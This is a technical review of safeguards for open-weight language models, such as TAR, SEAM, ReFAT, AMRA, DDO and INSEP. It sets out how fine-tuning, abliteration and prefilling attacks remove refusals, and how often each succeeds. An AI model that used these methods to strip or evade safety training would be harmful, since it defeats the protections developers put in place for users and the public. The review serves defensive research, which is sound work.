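Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed models by an average of four months on its index of general ability from January to May 2026 (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). The lag is longer in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026).

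If open-weight models lag closed ones by only six months, a safeguard won't stay unnecessary for long. In July 2025, shortly before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High risk in biology. A lag on general tests doesn't establish when an open-weight model matched ChatGPT Agent in biology, but it makes a delay of years unlikely.

Cybersecurity has changed more visibly. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Attacking Firefox is a different task from attacking the simulated networks of 2025, so the results don't measure a rate of progress. But they make it much harder to argue that an open-weight model without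 refusals would be too incompetent to do damage.

Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the High level if progress continued, and that safe releases would then need new methods, including ways to stop users from training a model for dangerous tasks.

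## Training against fine-tuning, and what it leaves exposed

Researchers were already looking for ways to stop users from training a model for dangerous tasks when OpenAI released gpt-oss. One approach is to simulate the attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful data, then adjusting the original so that the same attack works less well. Developers use ordinary safety training to find weights $\theta$ at which the model behaves well, and they use simulated attacks to find weights at which it will still behave well after someone changes them. Henderson and colleagues tried this on a small language model in 2023.

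*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts 15 defenses against harmful fine-tuning by how they are meant to stop the attacker. Twelve aim to keep the harmful training from working. The other three let it proceed but aim to make it ruin the model. TAR is the best-known example of the first strategy, and SEAM of the second.

### TAR: rehearsing the attack

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) designed Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) against an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune them for perhaps 500 steps, but can't spend a large fraction of what the original training cost. They considered only tampering by fine-tuning.

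TAR starts with a model that already has a safeguard. To protect refusal, this can be the model's existing refusal training. To restrict hazardous knowledge, the developer first applies an unlearning method that pushes the model's activations on hazardous text toward random vectors. TAR then repeats the following loop:

1. Copy the current weights $\theta$ and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for 64 steps. This is the inner loop, and it produces the attacked weights, $\text{attack}(\theta)$.
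2. Measure how badly the safeguard has failed in the attacked copy.
3. Calculate a change that would reduce the failure, and apply it to the original weights instead of the copy.
4. In the same update, penalize any loss of ordinary ability in the original model.
5. Discard the copy and start again from the new $\theta$.

The full objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})$$

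The first term, the outer loss, averages the tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ over attacks drawn from a training set, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$. The second term preserves ordinary ability, and the two $\lambda$s weight the two terms.

In step 3, Tamirisa and colleagues approximate the gradient by treating the attack's displacement of the weights as fixed. Suppose the model has a single weight $\theta$, which the attack moves to $\theta + d(\theta)$. By the chain rule, the slope of the outer loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}'(\theta + d)\,(1 + d'(\theta))$. Computing $d'(\theta)$ would mean tracing the effect of $\theta$ through all 64 steps of the attack. With the displacement fixed, $d'(\theta) = 0$ and only the first factor remains. If $\theta = 5$ and the attack moves it to 3, where the slope is 4, then a step of size 0.1 changes the original weight to $5 - 0.1 \times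 4 = 4.6$. The next attack, if it moves the weight by about the same amount, will end near 2.6, where the loss is lower.

The choice of outer loss mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximized the attacker's own training loss, the obvious choice, the model learned to make that loss explode for the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. For hazardous knowledge, they instead rewarded high entropy, meaning the attacked model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and gives little useful information. This eventually obstructed the simulated attacker at every step. For refusal, they used a preference loss that favors refusals over harmful answers.

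The term for ordinary ability is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta,x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2\big]$$

where $x$ is harmless text and $\theta_0$ is the model before the loop began. The first part is the usual loss for predicting the next token. The second keeps the residual stream on harmless text close to what it was.

Tamirisa and colleagues used up to 26 fine-tuning attacks in their own tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured hazardous knowledge with the WMDP benchmark, where guessing scores 25%. The table compares TAR with LLMU, which did best after the attacks among the unlearning methods they tested.

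| WMDP subject | Undefended | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attack | LLMU, average after attack | Harmless subjects, undefended → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

These results were striking at the time because the attacks undid most of what the other methods had achieved. The method also lowered performance on harmless subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

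The results for refusal were much weaker. In tests by TAR's designers, the average attack success rate after five fine-tuning attacks was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 8.1 to 6.3.

### SEAM: making harmful training destructive

A self-destructing defense like SEAM is supposed to leave the attacker with either a model that refuses or a useless one.

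Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, built SEAM around the gradients that training uses. A gradient lists how the loss would change with a small increase in each weight, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. An attacker's fine-tuning step changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_a$, where $\eta$ is the step size. For a small step, the ordinary loss changes by about

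$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_b \approx -\eta\,(g_a \cdot g_b)$$

If the gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and harmful training improves ordinary performance too. If they oppose each other, harmful training makes it worse. SEAM therefore adds the cosine between the gradients to the developer's training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}} = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

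If a model has two weights, with $g_a = (3, 4)$ and $g_b = (-4, -3)$, the dot product is $-24$ and the cosine is $-0.96$, close to the minimum of $-1$. With $\eta = 0.01$, one harmful step lowers the harmful loss by about 0.25 but raises the ordinary loss by about 0.24, so the attacker's progress is nearly matched by the model's loss of ordinary ability.

That damage might be small if the attack needed only a few steps. SEAM therefore has a second term that raises the loss on harmful answers before release, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage in the process. A third term trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also stabilizes it. When Wang and colleagues left that term out, the model's general performance fell almost to chance before any attack.

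SEAM barely lowered the unattacked Llama-2-7B's average on four ability tests, from 51.6% to 50.8%. Wang and colleagues then trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked the model with data from seven others. The strongest attack left the undefended model with a harmfulness score of 77.5% and an ability score of 48.9%. With SEAM, harmfulness was 0% because the output was no longer informative, and ability fell to 26.6%.

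The weakest attack in that test, however, narrowly succeeded against SEAM by Wang and colleagues' definition, which counts a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10% and its ability above 30%. The model defended by SEAM scored 11.7% for harmfulness and 49.7% for ability, while the undefended model's harmfulness reached 27.1%. The researchers left for future work a more thorough study of attackers who try to preserve the model's abilities while training it to do harm.

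### Three related defenses

RepNoise trains a model so that its activations on harmful answers resemble random noise, which should leave an attacker little to rebuild from. Vaccine disturbs the activations during safety training so the model learns refusals that can withstand the shifts caused by later fine-tuning. Booster simulates a single harmful training step and penalizes the model according to how much that step lowers its loss on harmful answers.

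### Repeating the tests

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) retested the released RepNoise and TAR models, mostly with attacks that each defense was claimed to resist. The results are more damaging because an unfair choice of attacks can't explain them.

Qi and colleagues began testing RepNoise with the original model, code and settings, except that they shuffled the attacker's training examples, which the original code always presented in the same order. They ran each attack five times, and the published results fell within the range they obtained. But for two of the three learning rates they tested, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat. An attacker who failed the first time could therefore succeed by running the same attack again.

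TAR had a similar problem. The TAR paper had reported that two attacks failed completely and a third raised biology accuracy only to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times and got above 60% with all three, close to the model's accuracy before TAR. The attacks succeeded more consistently when the researchers changed the training software or slightly adjusted the attack.

Some of TAR's apparent resistance came from unstable training. In the attacks it resisted best, the first few training steps produced enormous gradients, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. When training started smoothly, the attack reliably recovered most of the biology score, so TAR had made one way of training fail without making the knowledge hard to recover.

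The test format affected scores even without an attack. The first released TAR model scored about 25% on hazardous biology questions in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read the answers from its full replies, it scored above 45%. TAR's designers independently released a second version that fixed this, but it often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

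The second version had also lost far more ability than a general-knowledge test would suggest. Qi and colleagues measured these changes from the undefended model:

| Test | Undefended | Second TAR version |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2 | 32.2 |
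| HEx-PHI (harmful requests answered) | 4.3 | 18.8 |

The last two rows are especially bad results for a safeguard, because this version of TAR, which restricted biological knowledge, also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests in general.

An earlier version of the TAR paper reported a mean over 28 attacks, which hid another weakness. In biology, 20 of the 28 were variations of fine-tuning on one dataset. Both TAR's designers and Qi and colleagues found that one common type of fine-tuning got past the defense, but it accounted for only two of the 28 attacks and so hardly affected the mean. The earlier version also claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 training steps, while the version in the proceedings of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, claims hundreds.

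Qi and colleagues compare such defenses to safes rather than dismissing them as worthless. A testing laboratory may certify that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and the certificate is useful because it specifies the tools and the time. TAR's results could support a similarly specific claim, but it would be narrower than the one its designers first made.

### Training for longer

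Zloczower and colleagues tested a simpler change, letting the attack continue. They applied each of six defenses to four models. The defenses included Vaccine and Booster but not TAR, SEAM or RepNoise. They then fine-tuned each defended model on harmful examples at three learning rates, for up to 3,375 steps. In all 72 runs, the model ended more harmful than it had been at release. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished with 0.528.

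A defense called VAA was the main exception. It kept the harmfulness of one model, Zephyr-7B, below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model started with an ability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the original. VAA failed on other models, so it is unclear how much of this success is due to the defense.

The experiment also included CTRAP, a self-destructing defense. On Zephyr, the strongest attack raised the CTRAP model's harmfulness from 0.03 to 0.52 and lowered its ability only from 0.57 to 0.50. An attacker might well accept that loss of ability. SEAM uses a different mechanism and could do better, but the result shows that a model can start to self-destruct and still be useful to an attacker.

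*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same general weakness in defenses tested mostly on image models. Protection often deteriorated when the attacker differed from the one the developer had planned for.

### Attacks that skip the training

All of these tests involved fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (May 2026) tested attacks that don't train the model at all. They used SEAM and TAR to protect refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then attacked the resulting models by abliteration, by prefilling with one fixed opening phrase, and by both together. The table gives the share of harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset that a judge model scored as answered, along with each model's MMLU score before any attack.

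| Model | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% | 68.0 |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% | 63.0 |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% | 47.4 |

SEAM made the model refuse more often when nobody attacked it, but abliteration removed most of that advantage. TAR did considerably better, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by 20.6 points, so a developer using it would give up much of what made the model worth releasing.

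The abliteration figures are for a persistent attacker. Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any of them produced a harmful answer. Someone who wanted a single edited model would do less well. When the researchers chose one version in advance, using a separate set of requests, it succeeded 58% of the time against SEAM and only 6% against TAR. With ten chosen versions, the success rates were 70% against SEAM and 15% against TAR. Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one, but this can't explain SEAM's failure, because a single version succeeded 58% of the time.

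TAR's result is harder to interpret. Kuo and colleagues suggest that TAR helps by keeping the model's internal responses to harmful and harmless requests further apart, even after the attack. Their evidence is a set of plots, and a model with so much less ability may just give fewer answers that a judge would recognize as harmful. TAR also did not resist the attack on every model. On Gemma-3-1B, abliteration raised the success rate against TAR from 5% to 76%.

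Measurement choices also made a large difference. In another experiment with the 8B Llama model, Kuo and colleagues used a different judge and a different portion of BeaverTails, and abliteration succeeded 83% of the time against TAR, 98% against SEAM and 99% against the undefended model. The paper's tables also give inconsistent figures for TAR on two other benchmarks, with 62% and 68% for AdvBench, and 33% and 77% for HarmBench. TAR usually does better than SEAM, but the 26% figure is too precise and probably overstates TAR's resistance to abliteration.

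That experiment also included a fine-tuning attack in which 10% of the training examples were harmful. Its success rates were:

- Undefended: 76.6%
- RepNoise: 75.8%
- SEAM: 73.4%
- Booster: 71.8%
- Vaccine: 56.8%
- TAR: 50.4%

Only Vaccine and TAR made much difference to the attack that all five defenses were built to stop. SEAM's figure is surprising because Wang and colleagues had reported a harmfulness score of just 9.5% when 20% of the attacker's examples were harmful. The two studies used different models, judges and attack lengths, and trained SEAM on different data. The contrast suggests SEAM's protection depends heavily on the setting.

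The self-destructing model in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* had failed against training-free attacks too.

### Harm the model already knows

Kuo and colleagues attribute these failures to a rarely stated assumption behind the defenses, that an attacker has to teach the model to do harm through fine-tuning. But a model that refuses still has most of the knowledge from its original training, so an attacker often only has to remove the refusal. Abliteration does just that, and fine-tuning on harmful examples often does little more.

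SEAM's protection does not extend to abliteration. Changing the weights by a small amount $\Delta$ changes the ordinary loss by about $g_b \cdot \Delta$. SEAM trains the model so that this change in loss is positive when $\Delta = -\eta g_a$, the step that harmful fine-tuning would take. Abliteration changes each weight matrix by $-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}W$, which the attacker calculates from average activations without using $g_a$, and nothing in SEAM's loss makes that change raise the ordinary loss. In the experiment, an abliterated SEAM model scored 61.5 on MMLU, only 1.5 points less than before abliteration.

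TAR's objective has a similar gap. It averages over $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$, which contained only fine-tuning attacks, so any resistance TAR has to abliteration is a side effect.

The premise is sometimes true. For example, OpenAI trained gpt-oss further on biology to add competence. A defense that reliably blocked fine-tuning could still limit an attacker who needed the model to learn something new, but it would do little against one who wanted answers the model could already give.

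The original TAR experiments on hazardous knowledge differ somewhat from the cases Kuo and colleagues tested. If the knowledge were really gone, removing refusal could not bring it back. However, Qi and colleagues trained a TAR model on data chosen to exclude the supposedly removed biology knowledge and still recovered much of it, which suggests that TAR had mostly made the knowledge harder to reach.

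A developer could simulate more kinds of attack during training. Kuo and colleagues propose a defense called ART that simulates abliteration, and they report that combining it with TAR lowered the success rates of both abliteration and fine-tuning, though the rates were still high.

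## Defenses aimed at direction removal itself

ART belongs to a newer group of defenses that target abliteration directly. Abliteration has two steps, estimating the refusal direction and removing it, and a developer can try to disrupt either one. ReFAT, DeepRefusal, extended refusal and ART train the model to refuse even if an attacker finds and removes that direction. AMRA, DDO, Bait-and-Recover and INSEP are designed to make the attacker's estimate of the direction wrong.

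All eight methods have to be in place before the first release. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, points out that an attacker who can get the unprotected weights will abliterate those instead. So none of these methods can do much to protect a model whose ordinary weights are already public.

### Training refusal to survive removal

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT; Yu et al., 2025) ablates the refusal direction about half of the time while training the model to refuse harmful requests. It recalculates the direction every few steps because the weights keep changing. A model that relied on that direction alone would fail to refuse whenever it was ablated, so training rewards any other way of producing a refusal.

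*Decoy Direction Optimization* reports tests of a published ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Plain ablation got this model to answer 4.4% of harmful requests, compared with 85.1% for the undefended model. Some of that improvement came from refusing too much, since the ReFAT model answered only 60.4% of harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, while the original answered 94.8%. ReFAT also gave almost no protection against an automated attack that tries many weight edits and keeps the most successful one, which succeeded 85.3% of the time. On ReFAT versions of five other models, the success rate of plain ablation ranged from 0% (Yi-1.5-9B) to 57.6% (Mistral-7B).

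DeepRefusal, by Xie and colleagues (2025), also ablates the refusal direction at random during training. According to the survey of earlier work in *INSEP*, its designers tested it on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, against ablation, prefilling and two kinds of prompt attack. Extended refusal, by Abu Shairah and colleagues, spreads the refusal over more of the answer's tokens, so that less depends on the opening words, and doesn't simulate an attack. Its designers tested it against abliteration on three models and did not compare it with other defenses. The larger comparisons described below include neither method, so it is hard to say how the two rank.

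ART, which stands for abliteration-resistant tuning, works much like TAR but with a different simulated attack. At each training step, Kuo and colleagues abliterate copies of the model and keep the copy in which harmful answers have become most likely. They calculate a change that would make those answers less likely in the copy, then apply it to the original weights. The loss they minimize is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ar}} = -\log\big(\mathrm{CE}(\tilde\theta) + \varepsilon\big)$$

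Here $\tilde\theta$ is the abliterated weights, $\mathrm{CE}(\tilde\theta)$ is the abliterated model's loss on harmful answers, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. The logarithm keeps training from pushing this loss ever higher. Raising CE from 1 to 2 lowers $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ar}}$ by 0.69, but raising CE from 10 to 11 lowers $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ar}}$ by only 0.10. A second term preserves the responses the developer wants to keep.

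On Gemma-3-1B, ART reduced the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%, but it also made the model refuse 11% of ordinary harmless instructions, up from none. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate fell from 99% to 65%. These are real improvements, but the models still answered about half and two-thirds of harmful requests after an easy attack, so ART is not much of an obstacle.

### Giving the attacker the wrong direction

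The attacker calculates the refusal direction as a difference between average activations. If a developer can change those averages without changing how the model behaves, the attacker will calculate a direction that has little to do with refusal.

Truong's method, AMRA, begins by doing to the model roughly what an attacker would do. It removes a refusal direction from the output of a block, but it writes a random vector, the alias, in its place. In the simplest version, with $p$ as the refusal direction and $a$ as the alias, the block's output matrix becomes

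$$W' = W - p\,p^{\top}W + a\,p^{\top}W$$

The first two terms are the abliteration edit. The third makes the block write along the alias wherever it would have written along the refusal direction. AMRA then adjusts the matrices in later layers that read from the residual stream, so that they respond to the alias as they used to respond to the refusal direction.

Truong measured the result with a refusal score (not a percentage), which is higher when the model is more inclined to refuse. The table shows the score before and after abliteration, along with accuracy on school mathematics before any attack.

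| Model | Refusal score, before → after | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, undefended | 10.0 → 5.7 | 70.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, AMRA | 10.2 → 7.8 | 68.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, undefended | 7.1 → −16.0 | 56.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, AMRA | 7.2 → −1.3 | 33.6% |

AMRA roughly halved the loss of refusal on Llama with little loss of capability. On Gemma it prevented a larger share of the loss of refusal, but the refusal score still ended below zero and the model lost two-fifths of its mathematics score. Truong blames the stronger edit used on Gemma, which disturbs more of the residual stream. The study includes only one attack, plain directional ablation.

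DDO, or decoy direction optimization, leaves the refusal signal where it is and adds a much larger signal next to it. Muhamed, Diab and Smith rewrite a few neurons that contribute little to the model's output. Each rewritten neuron reads the refusal component $a$ of its input and writes a decoy vector at right angles to the refusal direction. The strength of the decoy is proportional to

$$g(a) = \beta a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)$$

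where $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a smooth switch that goes from 0 for very negative inputs to 1 for very positive ones. With $\beta = 1$, the strength is 8.6 at $a = 3$ but only 0.4 at $a = -3$. The decoy therefore appears mostly on harmful requests, and the attacker's averages pick it up as though it were the difference between harmful and harmless.

In the invented three-number model, the true difference in means was $(2, 1, 2)$, with length 3. Suppose a decoy adds $(12, 0, -12)$ to every harmful activation and nothing to the harmless ones. The attacker now measures a difference of $(14, 1, -10)$, with length about 17.2. Its cosine with the true refusal direction is $3/17.2 \approx 0.17$, so the two are nearly perpendicular. If a later block then writes $(2, 1, 2)$ to the residual stream, ablating the attacker's direction leaves about 2.9 of the original 3 units along the true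 refusal direction.

Muhamed and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an attacker removes one direction, that direction's overlap with refusal is at most the length of the refusal part of the measured difference divided by the length of the whole difference. This bound doesn't guarantee that refusal survives, because removing a direction nearly perpendicular to refusal can still subtract a fair amount of refusal from an activation that contains a very large decoy. The case for DDO therefore depends on experiments.

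In those experiments, DDO defended well against plain ablation. It lowered the attack's average success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 85.1% to 1.8%, and kept it below 10% in all six model families in the main tests. The Llama model still answered 91.6% of the harmless requests that look harmful. DDO takes about two minutes to run on a single processor, compared with one to fifteen hours for the trained defenses. The decoys do need to be optimized, since ablation still succeeded 72.3% of the time against random perpendicular decoys.

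DDO did less well against stronger attacks. The automated search succeeded 18.0% of the time, down from 88.7% without a defense. Against an attacker who repeatedly measured the defended model and updated the estimate, the worst result for a version with more varied decoys was 65%. ReFAT's worst result was 60%, and the best defense in that test, RepBend, which retrains the model's internal representations, reached 58%. So Muhamed and colleagues found nothing that held up well against a persistent attacker. (Some of ReFAT's apparent resistance came from damage to the model. By the end of the attack, its score on MT-Bench, the conversation test, had dropped from 7.4 to 4.0.)

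*Bait-and-Recover* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) separates the activations an attacker measures from those the model uses afterwards. A small addition to one layer, the bait, distorts the residual stream where the attacker would record it. Another addition in the next layer, the recovery, undoes the distortion before it can affect the answer. Gao and colleagues train the bait to make harmful and harmless activations harder to tell apart, and separately train the recovery to restore the original model's residual stream. They don't let the recovery objective change the bait, because the easiest way to meet that objective would be to stop the bait from distorting anything.

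The defense was tested on four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models against an automated search of 200 weight edits. The measure was the lowest refusal rate achieved by any edit that changed the model's output probabilities on harmless requests by a KL divergence of at most 0.10. This rate averaged 16.25% without the defense and 71.75% with it. General knowledge scores hardly changed with the defense, but the smallest model became about 4 points worse at following detailed instructions.

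The results depend on the limit on acceptable edits, which has the same purpose as the limit on lost ability in a claim of tamper resistance. With a limit ten times looser, the average lowest refusal rate was 54% with the defense and under 4% without it. An attacker who accepts a somewhat altered model could therefore reduce refusals more than the headline figure suggests. Gao and colleagues tested only the usual difference-in-means estimate and did not directly compare their defense with others.

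### INSEP: removing the difference itself

Decoys and aliases replace the signal that the attacker measures with a different one. INSEP, which a team at the bank J.P. Morgan published in 2026, tries to leave no signal along the measured direction. Brugere and colleagues define the separability of harmful requests $U$ and harmless requests $S$ in terms of the component $p = \hat r \cdot h$ of each activation along the refusal direction:

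$$d = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_U[p] - \mathbb{E}_S[p]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_U[p] + \mathrm{Var}_S[p]}$$

Separability is the squared difference between the two averages divided by the sum of the two variances. It is high when the averages are far apart compared with the spread within each group.

Suppose that harmful requests in some model have an average component of 5.7, harmless ones have an average of 2.7, and each group has a variance of 0.5. Then

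$$d = \frac{(5.7 - 2.7)^2}{0.5 + 0.5} = 9$$

The averages are about four standard deviations apart, so the groups barely overlap. Now suppose training brings the averages to 4.4 and 4.1 and raises each variance to 0.9:

$$d = \frac{(4.4 - 4.1)^2}{0.9 + 0.9} = 0.05$$

The averages are now a third of a standard deviation apart, so a single request's component is almost no help in telling whether the request is harmful. Shrinking the activations alone would not produce this result, because halving every activation in the first case would give $1.5^2/0.25$, which is still 9.

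At each training step, INSEP draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, picks the 64 of each that are easiest to separate, and adjusts the weights to make those less separable. Once each group is sorted by its values along one axis, the best choice is always a run of 64 consecutive requests. Each group has 65 such runs, so the program checks only $65^2 = 4{,}225$ pairs, even though there are about $10^{37}$ ways to choose 64 requests from each group.

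#### Keeping refusal

The easiest way to make harmful and harmless requests look alike is to have the model treat them alike. That would bring $d$ to zero, but the model would no longer refuse, and the developer would have done the attacker's work. Reducing separability can't be the only goal, so Brugere and colleagues add three terms to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_d\,\frac{d(\theta)}{d(\theta_0)} + \lambda_r\,\mathcal{R} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{C} + \lambda_p\,\mathcal{P}$$

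The first term is the separability relative to its starting value. $\mathcal{R}$ rewards the model for keeping the refusals it gave before training, and $\mathcal{C}$ rewards it for keeping its answers to harmless requests. $\mathcal{P}$ rewards refusals even when the answer begins with a compliant phrase, which is meant to protect against prefilling. To satisfy all four terms, the model has to base its refusals on something other than the position of its activations along $\hat r$.

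In experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, a StrongREJECT classifier scored harm from 0 to 1. Harm after plain ablation was 0.05 with all of these terms in place and 0.38 without the separability term. Without $\mathcal{C}$, harm stayed low, but the share of coherent responses to the test requests fell from 100% to 59%. Leaving out $\mathcal{R}$ raised harm only to 0.26, probably because $\mathcal{P}$ still trains the model to refuse.

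#### What INSEP leaves in the activations

On Llama-3.2-1B, the average gap between the groups at one layer fell from 2.13 to 0.09 during training, while the standard deviation within each group rose from 0.39 to 1.33. With these figures, the formula gives a separability of about 15 before training and well under 0.01 after.

However, the model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. A direction that accounts for how the activations vary, as well as their averages, separated the two groups almost perfectly. When Brugere and colleagues removed this direction to test whether refusal would disappear too, harm rose to 0.40 in the undefended model but only to 0.04 in the INSEP model, about the same as after ordinary ablation. Because the direction already separates the groups at the first layer of the undefended model, before the model could have processed much of the request,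 they conclude that it reflects what a prompt is about rather than the decision to refuse. This fits the evidence from Zhao and colleagues that a model can represent harm separately from refusal.

### Comparing seven defenses

Most designers of abliteration defenses have tested their method against one version of the attack and compared it with a few other defenses. Brugere and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, applying seven defenses to eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They tested INSEP, ReFAT, ART, AMRA and three general-purpose defenses: Booster; representation rerouting, which redirects a model's internal representations of harmful text; and LAT, a form of latent adversarial training. AMRA did not work with the structure of one model, Phi-4.

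They then ran five attacks on every defended model. Four edit the weights using directions estimated from activations, and the fifth is prefilling. To see how much the results varied by chance, they trained each defense three times and repeated three of the weight edits with different samples of requests.

#### How a broken model can look safe

A model that produces gibberish gives no harmful help, so a harm score alone would rank it as very safe. The researchers therefore combined harm with measures of whether the defended model still works:

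$$\text{composite} = (1 - \text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1 - \text{over-refusal}) \times \min\!\left(1, \frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{base}}}\right)$$

Coherence is the share of responses that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the question. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Taking the lowest of the three behavioral measures prevents high coherence from offsetting constant refusals. The last factor is the share of the original general-knowledge score that the model keeps.

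LAT on Llama-3.2-1B shows why this matters. Its harm score was 0.003, the lowest of any defense on that model, but it refused more than 86% of harmless requests. Its behavioral factor was 0.132, and its MMLU score had fallen from 46.7% to 30.9%, so

$$\text{composite} = 0.997 \times 0.132 \times \frac{30.9}{46.7} \approx 0.087$$

The undefended model scored 0.376. INSEP had a harm score of 0.088, higher than LAT's, but it refused only about 9% of harmless requests and kept its general knowledge, which gave it a composite score of 0.833.

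AMRA had the same problem as LAT. On Gemma-2-2B, it reduced the harm score to 0.007, but only 17% of the model's responses addressed the question. On six of the eight models, at least one defense achieved a lower harm score than INSEP, but each did so by damaging the model.

#### Results

The table gives averages over the eight models, or seven for AMRA. The worst-case composite uses only the most harmful attack on each defended model. The last column counts the models whose average-case composite was lower with the defense than without it.

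| Defense | Mean harm | Mean composite | Worst-case composite | Models where it did worse than no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 | 3 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 | 2 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 | 2 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 | 3 |
| No defense | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 | – |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 | 5 |
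| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 | 4 |

INSEP had the highest mean composite on all eight models. Its lead was larger in the worst case, which matters more for open weights, and it came first there on every model except Mistral-7B. On that model, its mean harm was 0.29 and its average-case lead over ART was too small to mean much.

Every other defense did worse than no defense on at least two models. A developer who chose one based on results for a single model could easily end up with a model less useful than the original.

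The composite score obscures a choice about how to weigh harm against capability. A model that works perfectly but answers half of all harmful requests scores about the same as one that answers none of them but fails at half of all other requests. These outcomes are very different for someone deciding whether a release could do serious damage. AMRA, for example, has the lowest composite in the table but the second-lowest harm.

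#### How far to trust the ranking

Brugere and colleagues, who designed INSEP, also ran the comparison, and several of their choices probably made the other defenses look weaker than they are. They rebuilt ReFAT, ART and AMRA from the published descriptions because the designers had not released code. Their version of ReFAT did especially badly, with more harm on average than no defense. In tests by Muhamed and colleagues, however, ReFAT cut the success of plain ablation from 85.1% to 4.4% on one model and from 66.5% to 7.4% on another. The models and training details differed, but the rebuilt version may also not have worked as intended.

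ART was handicapped by its published learning rate, which is meant for training all of a model's weights. Brugere and colleagues instead trained a smaller set of added weights, for which they say the rate is too low. They corrected it on two models and used the published rate on the other six. They also chose INSEP's training requests partly by comparing results on Llama-3.2-1B, one of the eight test models.

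They did give the rivals a second chance on Qwen2.5-7B. For INSEP and four other defenses, they tried about 100 settings each and looked at the best results:

| Defense | Composite, default settings | Composite, best of search |
|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.864 | 0.949 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.459 | 0.763 |
| AMRA | 0.416 | 0.743 |
| ART | 0.607 | 0.730 |
| ReFAT | 0.291 | 0.398 |

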